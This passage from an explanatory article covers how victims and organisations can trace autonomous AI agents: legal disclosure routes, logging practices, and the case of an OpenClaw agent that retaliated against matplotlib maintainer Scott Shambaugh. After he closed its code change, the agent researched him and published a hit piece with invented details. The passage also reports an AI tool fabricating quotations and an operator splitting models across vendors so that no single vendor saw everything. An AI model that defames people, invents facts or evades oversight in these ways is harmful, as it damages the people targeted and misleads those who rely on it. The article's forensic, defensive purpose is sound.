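The Stored Communications Act also limits what a subpoena can obtain in a civil case. A provider covered by the Act can disclose a customer's name and address, but not the content of the customer's communications. If the Act covers an agent service, a victim could learn who held the account but not see the instructions that person gave the agent. The victim would have to demand those from the account holder, who may have deleted them.

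English courts can make a similar order, named after the *Norwich Pharmacal* case of 1974, against a company that has become involved in someone else's wrongdoing through no fault of its own. The applicant normally pays the company's costs. The kettle shop could seek such an order against a British cloud host.

If the host is American, the shop can use a US statute, Section 1782, to ask a federal court to order the host to hand over evidence. It can do this before suing anyone, as long as it is seriously preparing a case. It may have to go to court again in another country if the host's customer turns out to be there.

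Police can obtain evidence from other countries, but the traditional route is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. Since October 2022, an agreement with the United States has let British authorities order data directly from American providers in serious criminal cases, though not to target people in the United States. The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, gives providers ten days to answer an order from another member state, or eight hours in an emergency. These routes help little against a reseller in a country that does not cooperate.

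### The maintainer and the agent that attacked him

When an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post in February 2026, he had no company to ask who operated it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. He had closed a code change proposed by the agent, MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved. The agent then researched him and published the post, which was about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and included invented details.

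Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three follow-up posts set out what he could learn. The posts are a better source than some of the press coverage. Shambaugh found that an Ars Technica article attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had fabricated, and the outlet took the article down.

Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an OpenClaw agent, because it identified itself as one. But people run OpenClaw on their own computers, so no central company could look up the operator or switch the agent off. Shambaugh thought it impossible to find out whose computer the agent was running on. He publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

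Robert Lehmann then showed him how to extract the agent's public activity from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. It is strong evidence that software was doing the posting, but a person could still have sent an instruction at any point. He also checked the activity by time of day for hints of the operator's time zone, but much of it was a response to other people, so the result probably reflected when American users were awake.

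To guard against false claims of ownership, Shambaugh also asked anyone who said the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. An impostor without access to one of those accounts could not have done this.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, in a statement on the agent's blog that The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates to mid-February. According to the statement, the agent was a "social experiment" that ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single vendor saw everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

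Whoever can post on the blog controls one of the agent's accounts, but that does not reveal their name. Shambaugh still calls the operator unverifiable. He found some clues to the person's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. The agent had researched and written long posts faster than a person could, and the operator's statement contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones. But the operator had waited six days and might have invented the whole account. Someone had also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story began to spread, though Shambaugh thought this was more likely the work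 of unconnected opportunists.

These estimates are Shambaugh's alone, and he had no access to the evidence that could settle the matter. The operator's messages to the agent were on the operator's machine and perhaps in the logs of several model vendors. Shambaugh might have obtained GitHub's sign-up and login records through a defamation suit against an unnamed defendant, and those records might have led to an internet provider or cloud host. He instead asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record and asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account stopped being active. He had identified the software and the account with high confidence, but all he learned about the operator was what the operator chose to tell him.

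### What to record in advance

Much of the evidence in these cases exists only if somebody has chosen to keep it. A site that wants to be able to trace an agent later should record:

- **The time in UTC, the full address and the source port of each connection.** Internet providers often put many customers behind one address, and the port (a number that separates their connections) lets the provider tell them apart. The IETF has recommended logging it since 2011.
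- **Complete request headers and the fingerprint of the encrypted opening.** A site behind a content delivery network may have to ask the network for the fingerprint. Signed requests also need a saved copy of the signer's key.
- **Logins, changes to accounts, orders and payment references**, together with any unique code that the site sent to each visitor.
- **Outgoing connections from the organisation's own servers.** The American cyber defence agency CISA, in CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), warns that attack agents may contact outside services while they break in or copy data out.
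- **Text and files that the agent leaves, in their original form.** A screenshot would probably have lost the difference between Shambaugh's two kinds of apostrophe.

CISA advises organisations to collect logs on a separate platform that their defenders monitor and protect from tampering. An intruder who takes over a server can delete the logs stored on it.

The FBI issued its first ARTEX alert on 13 November and traced malicious use back to at least August, so a company with only 30 days of logs could not have checked whether it was among the early targets. But detailed records of every visitor are a privacy risk, and data protection law in Britain and the EU forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A reasonable compromise is to keep connection and login records for several months, delete detailed behavioural data much sooner, and save a separate copy of everything relevant once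 an incident begins.

Most of the recent government advice is about keeping attackers out. Martin reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new. CISA makes the same point and recommends fewer systems on the open internet, prompt updates, logins that resist phishing, and accounts with no more access than they need. The FBI also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones for specific tasks. That would help attribution too, because far fewer people could have used a credential that works for an hour.

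Speed is the main new difficulty. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and it advises organisations to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically. Isolation can preserve evidence, but a hurried rebuild destroys it. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it erased the agents' message board. CISA tells organisations to practise collecting disk images and memory copies before an incident. That practice should also settle who can delay a rebuild until the copies are made.
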